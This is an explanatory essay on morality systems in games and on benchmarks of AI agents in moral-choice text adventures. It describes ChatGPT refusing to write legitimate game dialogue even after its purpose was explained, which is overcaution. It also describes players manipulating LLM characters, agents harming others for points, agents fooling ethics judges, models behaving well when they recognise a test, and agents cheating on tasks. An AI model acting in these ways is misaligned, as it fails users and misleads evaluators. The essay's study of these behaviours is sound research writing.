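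The public version of the game collected more than 12,000 pieces of moral reasoning. Its designers found that the AI drew broad conclusions from very little input, toned down extreme suggestions, and fell back on its own moral biases when players gave no guidance. Players became anxious, much like parents, as their pets grew more independent.

The creature in *Black & White* had little moral outlook of its own, so a cruel god could raise a cruel creature. The pet in *princi/pal* starts with opinions, which can change what it learns from the player. If a player tells it to take violent revenge on anyone who insults it, and it learns only to stand up for itself, other people are safer, but the player may believe it has learned the original lesson. Even a well-meaning player who answers the courtroom question with just "no" hasn't said anything about loyalty, perjury or what to do if the friend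 is innocent. The AI has to supply those views itself, and the player may not find out what they are until the pet is making its own decisions.

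## Can characters judge a player without a moral score?

Long before the pet in *princi/pal*, researchers in interactive fiction (stories that readers influence by typing or choosing) were building characters who respond to what a player says. A karma total doesn't help much with this. If a dinner guest insults the cooking, the cook may be furious while the cook's jealous brother is delighted, and a designer can't predict either reaction from a single score for the guest's goodness.

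Some researchers have replaced a moral score with models of social life, which record who did what to whom and how people in a particular setting usually respond. Casas-Roma and colleagues note that researchers seldom describe this work as being about morality, but think it would suit morality systems well. The fit is imperfect because what a group tolerates often differs from what is right.

### Thirty things a guest can say

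In *Façade*, a free game released in July 2005, the player visits two old friends, Grace and Trip, for drinks and finds their marriage falling apart. The player can walk around their apartment and type anything to them. In *Writing Façade* (2008), Mateas and Stern describe the five years they spent making the game.

Mateas and Stern explain elsewhere that they focused on what a player's remark does to the situation more than on its grammar or exact meaning. The program sorts each remark into one of about 30 social moves, such as praise, criticism or flirtation, without trying to understand everything the player types. If the player types "Grace isn't telling the truth", it should recognise a criticism of Grace. A second stage then chooses how she and Trip react, given what they were already arguing about.

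*Façade* still keeps scores, but none of them measures goodness. Early in the evening, one score tracks whose side the couple think the player is on, so gaining with Grace means losing with Trip. Another part of the program tracks touchy subjects such as sex and divorce, and pressing too hard on one can turn a friend against the player. Later, counters track how much Grace and Trip have each understood about their own problems. Players never see these numbers and have to judge where they stand from the couple's faces and voices.

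The sorting often went wrong. *Façade*'s creators estimated that the program misunderstood players about 30% of the time. In one session, Grace said she could return most of her furniture and start the room again, and the player asked why she would do that. The program classified the question as criticism of the room, which meant the player had taken a side. Grace replied, "I've been waiting for someone to say that!" and told Trip that the player was just being honest. Another player typed "I said one thing about italy" after being scolded for going on about it.

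*Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama* (Mehta, Dow and colleagues, 2007) examined how such mistakes affected the experience. Twelve people played three times each, using typed and spoken versions. They then watched recordings of the odd moments and explained what they had been thinking, and the researchers compared their explanations with the program's logs. Players often interpreted a mistake as part of the story. It probably helps that Grace and Trip are upset and self-absorbed, so it isn't very surprising when they ignore a guest or twist the guest's words.

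The researchers also found that *Façade* did worse when a character repeated back something the program had only half understood. Telephone booking systems, by contrast, are usually supposed to repeat what they heard ("You want to go to Leeds?") so that the customer can correct it. A player can imagine a reason for Trip to say "Yeah… As I was saying…", but it is much harder to imagine why Grace would answer "you're saying I'm... not communicative?" when the player has suggested that the couple talk in private.

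In an earlier playtest, Mateas and colleagues found that players even turned failed interactions into new goals. Although this helps a drama, it is a problem for moral feedback. A player who thinks Grace is angry about a tactless joke may apologise and be more careful next time, even though the program never registered the joke and was reacting to the word "Italy".

### An insult and an offer of friendship

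*Prom Week*, which a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz released in February 2012, avoids misreading players by not letting them type. The player directs 18 students in the week before a high-school dance, with goals such as finding a date for a boy called Zack. The player picks two students, then chooses one of the five things the first most wants to do to the second. The second student may accept or refuse.

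The decision comes from an engine called Comme il Faut, which McCoy, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut*, describe in detail. The engine has a large set of rules, each consisting of a condition and a weight. If *c*₁ is 1 when the first condition is true and 0 when it is false, and *w*₁ is its weight, a character's willingness to accept is

*V* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ + …

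*Prom Week* has more than 5,000 of these rules. According to UC Santa Cruz, the team found them by watching films and series such as *Mean Girls* and *Sex and the City* and noting patterns in how people treated each other.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the engine with two officers in the Napoleonic Wars. Alphonse makes scandalous remarks about Jean-Pierre's mother. The program stores the event with both men's names, the time, and two labels that a writer attached to the scene in advance, "risque" and "cruel". Later, Alphonse offers Jean-Pierre his friendship. Jean-Pierre accepts if the weights below, which are invented, add up to more than zero.

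| Condition | Before the insult | 3 turns after | 10 turns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphonse respects Jean-Pierre | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Both men love philosophy | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| They fight on opposite sides | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Alphonse was cruel to Jean-Pierre in the last 7 turns | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **−4** | **+2** |
| **Jean-Pierre's answer** | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

Like a karma system with more entries, the program keeps a sum, but it also records the events behind it, so a player who has lost a friend can find out why. When Jean-Pierre refuses, he can ask how Alphonse expects an answer "after you made scandalous remarks about my mother". The Expressive Intelligence Studio, the laboratory behind *Prom Week*, gives a similar example in which a student who did something mean hears about it in a later quarrel ("You stole my girlfriend!").

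The same insult can please somebody else. Under one of the game's rules, if one person is mean to you and a third person is later mean to them, you become more willing to befriend the third person, who has in effect defended your honour. Suppose Jean-Pierre had humiliated an officer called Henri the week before. Alphonse's insult would then make Jean-Pierre less willing to be his friend and Henri more willing.

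Alphonse can get around Jean-Pierre's memory by waiting until the insult is more than seven turns old. A writer can prevent this by making the rule cover the whole game, but then the insult counts against Alphonse forever, which is the same drawback that permanent penalties have in karma systems. Here, though, the writer can set different rules for different kinds of act. Jean-Pierre might remember cruelty for the whole game and rudeness for three turns, and another rule could apply only if an apology followed the insult.

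All this depends on the writers' labels, as *Ultima IV* depended on its tags for creatures. Every character also learns of every event immediately, as the villagers do in *Fable*. *Mismanor*, a later prototype built on the same engine, added records of which characters know which facts, which made secrets and gossip possible.

The rules also describe a particular society, with its prejudices. In an example from *Prom Week*, Simon has a crush on his popular friend Naomi. He once embarrassed himself by mistaking her request for homework help for a romantic advance. When he asks her out, she turns him down, though kindly because they are friends. She refuses partly because the rules make popular students reluctant to date unpopular ones, especially those who have recently embarrassed themselves. Simon hasn't done anything wrong. The engine calculated how a teenager in a film would probably treat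 him, and it would apply the customs of a much crueller school just as reliably.

### What players did with 5,000 rules

McCoy and colleagues analysed records from the first three months after the game's release. In 263 complete playthroughs of Simon's story, no two players made the same series of moves. On average, they achieved 2.3 of Simon's five goals, some of which take several turns of preparation. Players had at least 100 possible opening moves but used only 11, which the researchers take as a sign that people were pursuing goals rather than clicking at random. The game's hints about whom to befriend may also have narrowed the choice. A few players tried to "woo" the same way six times in a row.

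So players could use the rules, but a list of their moves doesn't show what they thought they were doing. Someone who has Simon confide in Naomi may care about him or may just want the points for a friendship. *Evaluating AI-Based Games through Retellings* (Kreminski, Samuel and colleagues, 2019) proposes studying the stories people tell about a game after playing it, which can show how they interpreted events.

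In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Impressions*, the reviewer liked *Prom Week* but said that making one teenager insult another, so that the victim's enemy would become a friend, "just made me feel bad about myself". The strategy exploits the rule about defending someone's honour. Players also earn points that they can spend to see how a character will react, learn why, or change the reaction to the one they want. The A.V. Club's reviewer was less forgiving and thought this turned everything into "an exercise in manipulation and control".

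Critics had said much the same about karma meters. Without a moral score, players found something else to optimise, and the visible reasons helped them do it. But the first reviewer's discomfort is interesting because this trick needed a victim and the player had to watch the scene, whereas people who farmed karma with bottles of water were exploiting a number.

### Bad manners at a Regency dinner

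*Versu* was a collection of interactive stories for the iPad. Richard Evans, who had designed the creature in *Black & White*, worked on it with Emily Short, a well-known writer of interactive fiction. Some stories take place in a version of Jane Austen's England, where the player might be a young woman at a dinner party deciding whether to flirt with a disreputable poet. Linden Lab published *Versu* in February 2013 and withdrew it a year later, according to *A Family Supper*, an essay about one of the stories.

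*Versu* (Evans and Short, 2014) describes stories built from "social practices", which are recurring situations, such as a dinner, a conversation or a game of cards, that offer each participant things to do according to their role. Several run at once, so a guest at dinner can take more soup as part of one practice and answer a question as part of another. Each character chooses among the actions the practices offer.

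Many practices also include norms. Suppose the player's character insults the wine. The dinner practice records the broken norm and starts a smaller practice, which gives the other guests ways to respond. They can disapprove, forgive, get angry or, in extreme cases, throw the culprit out. These responses are actions too, so the other guests can judge them. A guest who makes a fuss about a harmless remark may get a reputation as a prude.

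Characters form separate opinions of how well someone performs each of their roles. They may think a man well bred and amusing but a terrible prospect as a husband. Each opinion has a value and an explanation, such as that Mr Darcy is a bad suitor because he was rude at the dance. Characters can share their opinions, and listeners may believe them, as when Elizabeth comes to think Darcy dishonourable after talking to Mr Wickham. Short (2013) says in the design article *Versu* that a separate file for each genre specifies how characters judge one another, so an office comedy needn't share the standards of a Regency drawing room.

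*Façade* hid its scores so well that players found it hard to tell how they were doing. *Versu* shows a portrait of each character with their current mood, and players can click on it to see whom the mood is about and what caused it. The program can show the cause because it stores it with the emotion.

A *Versu* character chooses an action by trying each option in the program's model of the world, adding up how many of its desires the result would satisfy, and undoing the change. It then does whatever scored highest. Unlike City-Swimmer, the thief in *Oblivion* who never considered the guards, a *Versu* character can see that an act would break a norm before committing it, and most have a strong desire not to. However, they look only at immediate results, so a character could still choose an act that leads to trouble two steps later.

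A strong desire can also lose to several weaker ones. Brown, the poet, enjoys annoying upper-class men and gets 20 points for each one he annoys. Suppose he loses 50 points for breaking a norm (an invented figure). A remark that offends one man scores 20 − 50 = −30, so he keeps quiet. With two men the score is −10, and he still keeps quiet. With three it is 60 − 50 = +10, so he makes the remark. Someone who tested him with only one or two of these men present would wrongly conclude that he had learned some manners.

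*Versu* had more than 300 desires, and Evans and Short call the job of balancing them difficult and unrewarding, even though they had good tools for it. An inspector showed the score of every action a character had considered and the reasons for each score, and another program played hundreds of games at once to look for strange behaviour. Some problems were harder to fix than to find. When guests in the murder mystery discovered the body, the flirtation practice still gave them chances to flirt. The designers let one practice block all the others, but this also blocked appropriate reactions, such as weeping.

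The characters' disagreements are also limited. To save memory, the program mostly gives them one shared picture of the world, so they can't fully misunderstand each other, and it can't represent what Mr Quinn believes about Lucy's beliefs. They also share one understanding of each practice. Two guests may differ over how much to mind an insult to the wine, but neither can think it perfectly polite. Evans and Short report good reviews and user ratings but ran no controlled experiments, so we don't know how well players understood the characters' judgments.

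### Writing 1,325 lines of moral argument

*Argument Box*, another project from Santa Cruz, aimed to create characters with different principles. In *Modeling Morality-Based Argumentation for Believable Game Characters*, AlJammaz, Mateas and Wardrip-Fruin (2023) give an unusually frank account of what went wrong. In the game, characters come to the player with gossip about a neighbour, and the player tries to change their minds. Each character holds one of two moralities described by the linguist George Lakoff. Characters with the "strict father" morality value authority, self-discipline and respect for boundaries, while those with the "nurturant parent" morality value empathy, fairness and care.

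In the first version, characters had 29 possible opinions on everyday matters, such as that love is for fools. Each opinion needed up to 19 pieces of text for introductions, agreements, disagreements and so on, making 551. The designers then needed replies about 54 kinds of behaviour, from butchering animals to repeated divorce, which came to 387 for each morality. The total was

551 + 2 × 387 = 1,325,

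without counting generic replies. A branching story might need as many lines, but its writer knows which line follows which. Here the lines could follow one another in many different orders, and whenever the designers changed the system, the writer had to revise them.

The conversations still didn't make sense. In one, a character defended a butcher by saying that people need to eat. The player disagreed, then brought up the butcher's habit of flirting with others while in a relationship. A player would naturally see this as further evidence about the butcher's character, but the program classified flirting as a social topic and treated it as a change of subject. The character replied that the butcher was open and friendly and that anyone with so many friends must be good.

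AlJammaz and colleagues started again with a society of talking animals, where a character might disapprove of a carnivore dating a herbivore. The player now picks from four or five arguments, with key phrases in bold, and a bar shows how close the character is to giving in. Arguments from the character's own morality work best. The designers kept each conversation to related topics and used ChatGPT to help write the lines, which they edited by hand. ChatGPT refused to write some of them because the subjects were controversial, even after the designers explained that the lines were for a game.

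In informal tests, members of the laboratory talked aloud as they played. Most worked out what a character cared about by trial and error, and one reasoned about the whole morality at once ("building a model of Amrock, strict father"). Others talked themselves out of correct answers, confused self-discipline with personal growth, or forgot what a character believed by the time it came back. Another wondered why no argument got a better reaction than "appreciated". The designers suspect that the best reply was no longer available, because characters use their strongest argument first and nobody can use the same value twice in a conversation. One player complained of repetition, since the designers had finished only three topics. People who work in a games laboratory probably find such systems easier than most players would.

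*Argument Box* rewards players for understanding a morality they may not share, which is a useful skill. It doesn't reward them for being right or sincere. A player who believes in empathy has to appeal to order and boundaries to win over a strict character, and someone with no moral views can make the same appeal equally well.

### Darth Vader's language

The designers of *Argument Box* checked ChatGPT's lines before any player saw them. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, its online shooting game. Players could recruit Vader to their team and speak to him aloud. Google's Gemini language model composed his answers during play, so Epic could not check them first. Software from ElevenLabs read them in a voice modelled on that of the late James Earl Jones, whose family had agreed to it.

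Within hours, players were sharing recordings of Vader swearing and using a slur. They had led him in conversation to repeat or comment on words he wasn't supposed to say. In one popular clip, he swore while scolding a streamer for vulgarity. This was in character, since Vader would correct a subordinate's manners, but it was inappropriate for a game that many children play. Epic said it released a fix within half an hour of the incident, and it kept the character in the game.

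*Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game from the Chinese developer Everstone Studio, came out worldwide in November 2025. Players can type freely to some of its characters, and a language model writes the replies. A player who resolves a character's worry in conversation can become that character's friend and receive gifts. These rewards gave players a reason to persuade characters beyond making funny clips.

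Players soon described two shortcuts. One was to write, as narration, that they had already done whatever the character wanted. The character often believed it and was grateful. The other was to keep repeating the end of the character's last sentence as a question, a habit of the hero of the *Metal Gear* games. The character explained further, found the conversation satisfying, and eventually declared the problem solved.

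The second trick reverses what happens in *Façade*, where Grace and Trip say something vague and the player supplies a meaning. Here the player says almost nothing, and the language model fills in both the player's wisdom as a listener and the character's relief, because it has learned from many conversations in which one person listens and the other feels better.

The first trick works if the conversation is the only evidence the model has. In a novel, a sentence saying that the hero returned the lost sword makes it true. It makes sense for a model that continues text to treat such a sentence as true too, unless something outside the conversation contradicts it. In *Versu*, a guest's claim that he apologised doesn't make it true, because the program keeps its own record of what has happened.

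### Who decides on the reward?

Characters built from rules are easier to correct than characters run by a language model. When Jean-Pierre refuses Alphonse's friendship, a programmer can list the four conditions that mattered, see that cruelty counted for −6, and change it to −4. If a character run by a language model refuses, the programmer can ask it why and will get a sensible answer, but that answer is also generated text and may not describe what caused the refusal. Changing the model's instructions might fix this conversation and make another worse.

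The language model can take part in conversations nobody planned. It would have little trouble with "Maybe you should talk in private", and it could discuss whether the butcher's flirting has anything to do with his trade without 1,325 prepared lines. A designer who went back to menus to stop players cheating would lose this advantage.

One compromise is to use the model for dialogue and leave rewards and permissions to ordinary code. Suppose an innkeeper has lost a horse and will give a sword to whoever brings it back. If the model determines when the problem is solved, a player can get the sword by typing that the horse is in the stable. In the safer design, the model identifies the player's claim to have returned the horse, and the code checks the stable. If the horse is there, the code gives the player the sword and the model writes the innkeeper's thanks. If not, the code can record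 a lie, with the player's name and the reason, and the innkeeper can bring it up the next time they meet.

The model can still misread the player, as *Façade*'s program did, but a misreading can no longer add a sword to the game. The code can also block actions that no conversation should lead to. A guard who has no command for opening the treasury can't open it, even if he's convinced that the player is the king.

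For some problems, the game has no physical result to check. If the innkeeper is grieving and the player offers comfort, only the conversation shows whether the player did it well, so the model has to judge. The designer can limit the harm from a mistake by making the gift small and giving it only once. A player who fools the model by repeating the innkeeper's words back as questions then gets only one bowl of soup.

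This wouldn't have helped Epic, because the problem was what Vader said. To prevent that, a program has to check each line before the character speaks it, and any such program will miss some offensive lines and block some harmless ones.

Fixed code also brings back the rigidity that language models were meant to remove. If the player can't find the innkeeper's horse and buys a better one instead, a human referee would probably hand over the sword. The model may also recognize that this solves the problem, but the code checks only for the old horse, so the player doesn't get the sword.

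## How do AI agents behave when they play games of moral choice?

Researchers have had AI agents play games that offer points for doing harm, to see how the agents behave. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The player types commands such as "take watch" and earns points for solving puzzles.

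These points are a poor guide to right and wrong. Squeezing a lizard to death earns 3 points, while helping an old man haul up a chest earns nothing. Torturing a princess loses the player 10 points, and so does searching some leaves, which then blow away. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Infocom's designers presumably meant the points to track progress and expected players to bring their own morals, which an agent that learns only from points doesn't have.

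To measure harm separately, students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked each line where something morally relevant happened and recorded whether it was good or bad, whom it affected and its degree of seriousness. Trespassing has a degree of 1, theft 2 and killing a person 3. The labels ignore justifications, so stealing a key to free a prisoner would still count as theft. An agent's harm score is the sum of the degrees of everything bad it does to others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the degrees as a ranking, but adding them up makes three thefts as bad as two killings.

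### A conscience that lowers the value of a command

The agent in these experiments uses a small language model to suggest commands, then learns an estimate *Q* of how many points each command will eventually bring. Hendrycks and colleagues added a judge, a second language model trained on examples of everyday moral judgements. The judge receives each command as a short sentence, such as "I take watch.", and gives it a score *f* for how immoral it sounds. If *f* is above a threshold τ, the program lowers the command's value before the agent chooses:

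*Q′* = *Q* − γ if *f* > τ, and *Q′* = *Q* otherwise.

The experiments set γ to 10, which in effect bans the command. They also tested subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each immoral action, but an agent could then kill the lizard and still gain 2.5 points.

| Player | Harm per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with a penalty on its reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
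| Agent with the judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with the students' labels as judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Experts' walkthroughs | 14.12 | 100% |

The judge reduced harm by about 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, apparently because it divides the reduction by the smaller figure.) The agent scored almost as many points with the judge as without it, but it scored few either way. Even the experts, who took few unnecessary immoral actions, had a harm score of 14.12, so finishing these games seems to require some wrongdoing. A stronger agent with the same judge might have got stuck at a point where it had to steal to continue.

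### Points and violations in MACHIAVELLI

An agent can get further into a story if it picks actions from a menu and doesn't have to invent commands. MACHIAVELLI, a test that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, uses 134 stories of this kind with more than 572,000 scenes. Pan and colleagues had language models label the scenes and reported that the models did this better than human annotators. The labels give three measures of conduct:

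- Ethical violations are actions that break a rule, such as those against lying, stealing and killing.
- Disutility counts the scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.
- Power adds up physical energy, money, social influence and effects on other people's well-being. By this measure, a character who becomes a well-paid doctor is seeking power.

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents that learned to collect points without any ethical limits were the best at reaching their goals and the most unethical. GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between reaching its goals and behaving ethically.

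Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran a similar comparison on ten of the stories. They picked stories with many kinds of wrongdoing, so the conflict between points and conduct may be stronger than in an average story. They report points as a percentage of the maximum, and misconduct on a scale where an agent that chooses at random scores 100 on each measure.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
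|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained for points with a judge | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2, told to be ethical | 12.4% | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Training for points made the agent much better at the stories, but it also made it behave much worse. The third row suggests that most of this misconduct wasn't needed to score well. An agent trained with a judge kept 93% of the points and committed only slightly more violations than random choices would. The first trained agent had apparently learned many harmful actions that earned few points, because nothing in its reward discouraged them.

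Llama 2, a small and now very old language model, behaved about as well as an agent choosing at random and earned about as many points. Its results therefore don't show that it gave up points for its principles.

### Steering at the moment of choice

Developers who train an agent with a judge have to train it again if they change their minds about which values matter. To avoid this, Mujtaba and colleagues changed only how the trained agent picks each action, a method they call test-time policy shaping.

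They trained a separate judge for each kind of wrongdoing. In a given scene, the judge gives every available action *a* a score *C*(*a*), which is higher the more likely the action is to involve, say, killing. The program turns these scores into probabilities that favour the actions least likely to involve it:

*P*(judge, *a*) = e^(−*C*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of e^(−*C*) over all the actions.

The agent's own estimates of future points give a second set of probabilities, and the program mixes the two:

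π(*a*) = (1 − α) × *P*(agent, *a*) + α × *P*(judge, *a*).

The number α runs from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the judge does. Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 80% and sneak past with probability 20%, while the judge's probabilities are 10% and 90%. With α at 0.5, the chance of a killing is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. With α at 0.8, it is 24%. (These probabilities are invented.)

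With α at 0.5, the steered agent's violations in the ten stories fell from 162 to 100 and its power from 164 to 96, but its points also fell from 29.7% to 15.6%. With the judge in full control, violations fell to 95 and points to 11.9%, no better than random play. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method behaves more ethically than the agent trained with a judge. The steered agent did reduce violations slightly more, by 62 compared with 56, but it lost 14 percentage points of its score, while the agent trained with a judge lost 2.

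The formula suggests that the agent loses points because the judge affects its choices even in harmless scenes. Most scenes don't involve killing, so a judge that checks only for killing rates all the actions in them about equally. Suppose a scene offers three harmless actions, and the agent would always choose the best one without steering. The judge gives each action a probability of about a third, so with α at 0.5 the agent chooses the best one only 67% of the time. The judge used in training intervenes only when an action's score crosses a threshold, so it doesn't affect harmless scenes. Adding a threshold to the steering as well would probably recover many of the lost points.

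Steering against one kind of wrongdoing can also increase another. In these stories, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to fighting on the menu. Mujtaba and colleagues also took the agent trained with a judge and reversed a sign in the formula, so that the judge favoured harmful actions. The agent's rates of deception and killing rose close to those of the agent that had never had a judge.

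### Language models in the same adventures

Newer language models can play the Infocom games without any training on them. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave each model the name of the game and the full history of the session. The model could enter up to 500 commands and return to any earlier step. The instructions describe the model as a game player whose goal is to finish the game, and include no request to behave well.

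Without hints, GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the checkpoints on average, and no model finished a game. With Infocom's official hint booklets, GPT-5 reached 70% and finished five of the 25 games. Phan and colleagues measured harm with the labels from 2021, again as a total, which makes the scores hard to compare. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest total without hints, 7.4, but reached only 4.8% of the checkpoints. GPT-5's total was 17.2, but it did less than a third as much harm as Llama 4 Scout per percentage point of progress.

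Longer sessions also raise total harm. When Phan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue from 500 to 800 commands, its progress rose from 23.2% to 25.4% and its harm from 15.9 to 39.8. They noticed that agents repeat old actions more as a session gets longer, so some of the extra harm may come from repeating the same act. A player who hits a troll thirty times does more violence than one who hits it once, but may only be stuck.

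The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* includes scores from both families of games for eight models available in May. The MACHIAVELLI column covers only deception. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Deception in MACHIAVELLI | Harm in TextQuests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7 | 18.8 |
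| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

The two columns rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 deceived least but had the second-highest harm score. A model could be both honest and violent, so neither score alone measures how moral it is in general. Grok 4.3 scored 3.9 for harm, while its predecessor, Grok 4, had the highest harm score in the 2025 results, at 30.4 without hints. The newer model may behave far better, or it may have got stuck early in places where there was nobody to hurt. We can't tell which, because the index doesn't give its progress.

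The organisation that runs both tests averages their scores with those from four others into a single risk score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Like a karma total, this average lets good behaviour in one area offset bad behaviour in another. Grok 4.3 scored 90.1, where lower is again better, on a test of how well agents resist malicious instructions. Its good behaviour in text adventures partly offset that score in the average, but this is little reassurance to someone worried about criminals misusing the model.

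### Would a chatbot shoot an android?

Other researchers have used recent story games in which moral choices are central to the plot. For *ChatGPT*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Micu (2026) gave five chatbots six choices from each of two games and repeated each choice five times. In *Life is Strange Remastered*, the player is a student who can rewind time. In *Detroit: Become Human*, the player controls androids in a future where people own them. The choices Micu used from this game come from a scene in which one android negotiates with another that has taken a girl hostage.

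Like most people playing for the first time, the chatbots were usually kind. All of them normally comforted a bully covered in paint when they could have mocked her, although Falcon mocked her in two of its five attempts. In the hostage scene, Micu told the chatbots how each choice changed their chance of success, but they largely ignored this. All of them began by empathising with the hostage-taker, even though doing so lowers the chance by two percentage points.

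This is limited evidence that a visible score doesn't turn chatbots into reactive players, who treat a game as a system to optimise. The instructions asked the chatbots to explain why their choice was "the morally correct one", and a person who had to defend every move on moral grounds would probably also pay less attention to the score.

Micu concludes that ChatGPT, Claude, Falcon and Grok lean towards utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest overall well-being, and that Mistral's Le Chat leans towards deontology, which is based on duties. This depends on how Micu classified the options. For example, when Max has seen a student with a gun, Micu classifies telling the principal as utilitarian because it protects other people, and keeping quiet as deontological because Max has no proof. Someone could just as well argue that Max has a duty to report the student.

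Micu checked the classification by giving it to Gemini, with the reasons for it, and asking whether the reasoning was consistent. Gemini rated it "90% consistent", but Micu acknowledges that it may have just been agreeing with the user. The chatbots often named a different moral theory from the one Micu had assigned to their choice. Micu takes this as a sign that their explanations are unreliable, but it could also mean that the labels are debatable, and the experiment can't separate the two.

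*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them fairly old, on six chapters of *Detroit*, using screenshots as well as text. It also tested them on three short dilemmas in which the model is an android. In the first, nearly every model would sacrifice another android to save a human. In the second, most would sacrifice one to protect information that could save a human. But in the third, where they had to shoot an android to get such information, seven of the 12 usually refused. GPT-4o mini put the humans first in 100% of its answers to the first dilemma, 99% to the second and none to the third.

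Li and colleagues call this inconsistent, but many people make a similar distinction between pulling a lever and killing with their own hands, as in the trolley problems in *The Great Fire*. A model may have learned this distinction from human writing.

### The answer key

Every score in these studies depends on how researchers labelled the choices. In the last scene of *ABHBench*, for example, an android detective can get information by shooting another android, which is defenceless. Li and colleagues gave shooting +1 for harmlessness, because the information helps to protect humans, and gave refusing −1. Under a rule that also counted androids as possible victims, refusing would earn +1.

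Three of the paper's authors rated the options separately before settling their disagreements, and their ratings matched closely, with an agreement score of 0.878 out of 1. This shows that they applied their definition consistently, but not that the definition is good. Similarly, if a second programmer at Origin had tagged the same creatures as evil, that wouldn't have shown that slimes are evil.

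Labels from language models cost less than those from hired workers and may be more accurate, but they add the risk that the labelling model and the agent being tested have the same flaws. For example, if the labelling model often fails to label flattery as manipulation, an agent built on a similar model may flatter people freely and still score well. Using more models to label the scenes won't help much if they learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. Human experts could check a random sample of scenes, including some that the model marked as harmless.

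### Does the model know it is in a story?

Language models have probably read about these games, because players have posted walkthroughs and argued about the choices online for years. A model that spares an android in *Detroit* may therefore be repeating a popular answer. During Micu's first trials, Grok brought up events from later in the story. Micu then told the chatbots not to search for the "correct" outcome, but a model could still draw on what it already remembered.

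Memorization seems to have helped less in the Infocom games. Their solutions have been public for decades, but no model in *TextQuests* finished one without hints. Still, a model that can't reproduce the steps for opening a gate can have learned that players are supposed to kill the troll. Researchers could test whether this affects a model's choices by rewriting a scene with new names and a new setting but the same options and consequences. If the choices changed, the model was probably responding to the familiar story.

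A model that recognises fiction may also apply different standards to it, as people do. Someone who robs a house in *Zork* hasn't shown any interest in real burglary, and a model told to finish the game has a good reason to take the treasure. Its harm score then partly measures how willing it is to follow the rules of the genre. A good score can also mislead, if the model behaves well in a story because it recognises a test of its morals.

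The form of the test makes a large difference to what models choose. In *ABHBench*, nine of the 12 models made significantly different choices when Li and colleagues replaced a bare written dilemma with the matching scene from the game. The text a model reads beforehand also matters. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that placing negative stories before a standard test of moral judgement made most models less accurate, even when the stories were about everyday life rather than extreme crimes. A model that has played 400 turns of a violent adventure makes its next choice after reading a long negative story.

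*TPvG* (2026) tests models on choices between their own benefit and other people's pain. Its purpose is to find out how their answers change with the format of the task, "not to certify models as morally competent decision-makers". Games are well suited to this purpose because a researcher can change one thing at a time, such as the reward for theft, and see whether the model starts stealing.

### Can an agent fool its judge?

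An agent steered by a judge might learn to satisfy the judge without behaving better. The judge in the Infocom games looks easy to fool because it receives only the command. "I take watch." sounds innocent whether the watch belongs to the player or to a murdered man. If the judge blocks "kill lizard" but allows "squeeze lizard", and both earn 3 points, an agent that learns from points will learn to squeeze the lizard.

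The judge got only 63.4% of the cases right on a hard test of moral judgement. Harm fell by 1.23 with the judge and by 3.00 with the students' labels in its place, so the judge prevented about 41% of the harm that a perfect one would have. These results don't show that the agent had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, because it may have run into them by accident.

None of these experiments tested the difference directly. Researchers could do so by recording how often the judge misses harmful actions at the start and end of training. A miss rate that stays at 30% would mean the judge is just mediocre, while a rise from 30% to 80% would mean the agent is finding harmful actions that the judge can't recognise.

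In MACHIAVELLI, the agent trained with a judge could have learned to fool it, because the judge influenced the agent's training. The agent's violations still fell from 162 to 106, as counted by the benchmark's labels rather than the judge's verdicts, so fooling the judge can't explain most of the improvement. Test-time steering is safer in this respect, since an agent that has finished training can't adapt to a judge added afterwards. Steering loses this protection if developers later train the agent on its steered behaviour, or if the agent is a language model that can work out during play which wordings the judge accepts.

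A stricter judge would catch more wrongdoing, but it would also block more harmless actions. Mujtaba and colleagues' data contain nearly 100 choices that involve killing and almost 20,000 that don't. On average, their judges caught about 90% of wrongdoing and were correct about 89% of the time. At those rates, a judge that looked for killing would catch about 90 of the killings and wrongly flag some 2,200 other choices. An agent that avoided every flagged action would rarely kill anyone, but more than 95% of the actions it avoided would be harmless.

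## Do today's AI systems exploit their rules as players did?

The agents in MACHIAVELLI did their harm inside stories. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists results from across the range.

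| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
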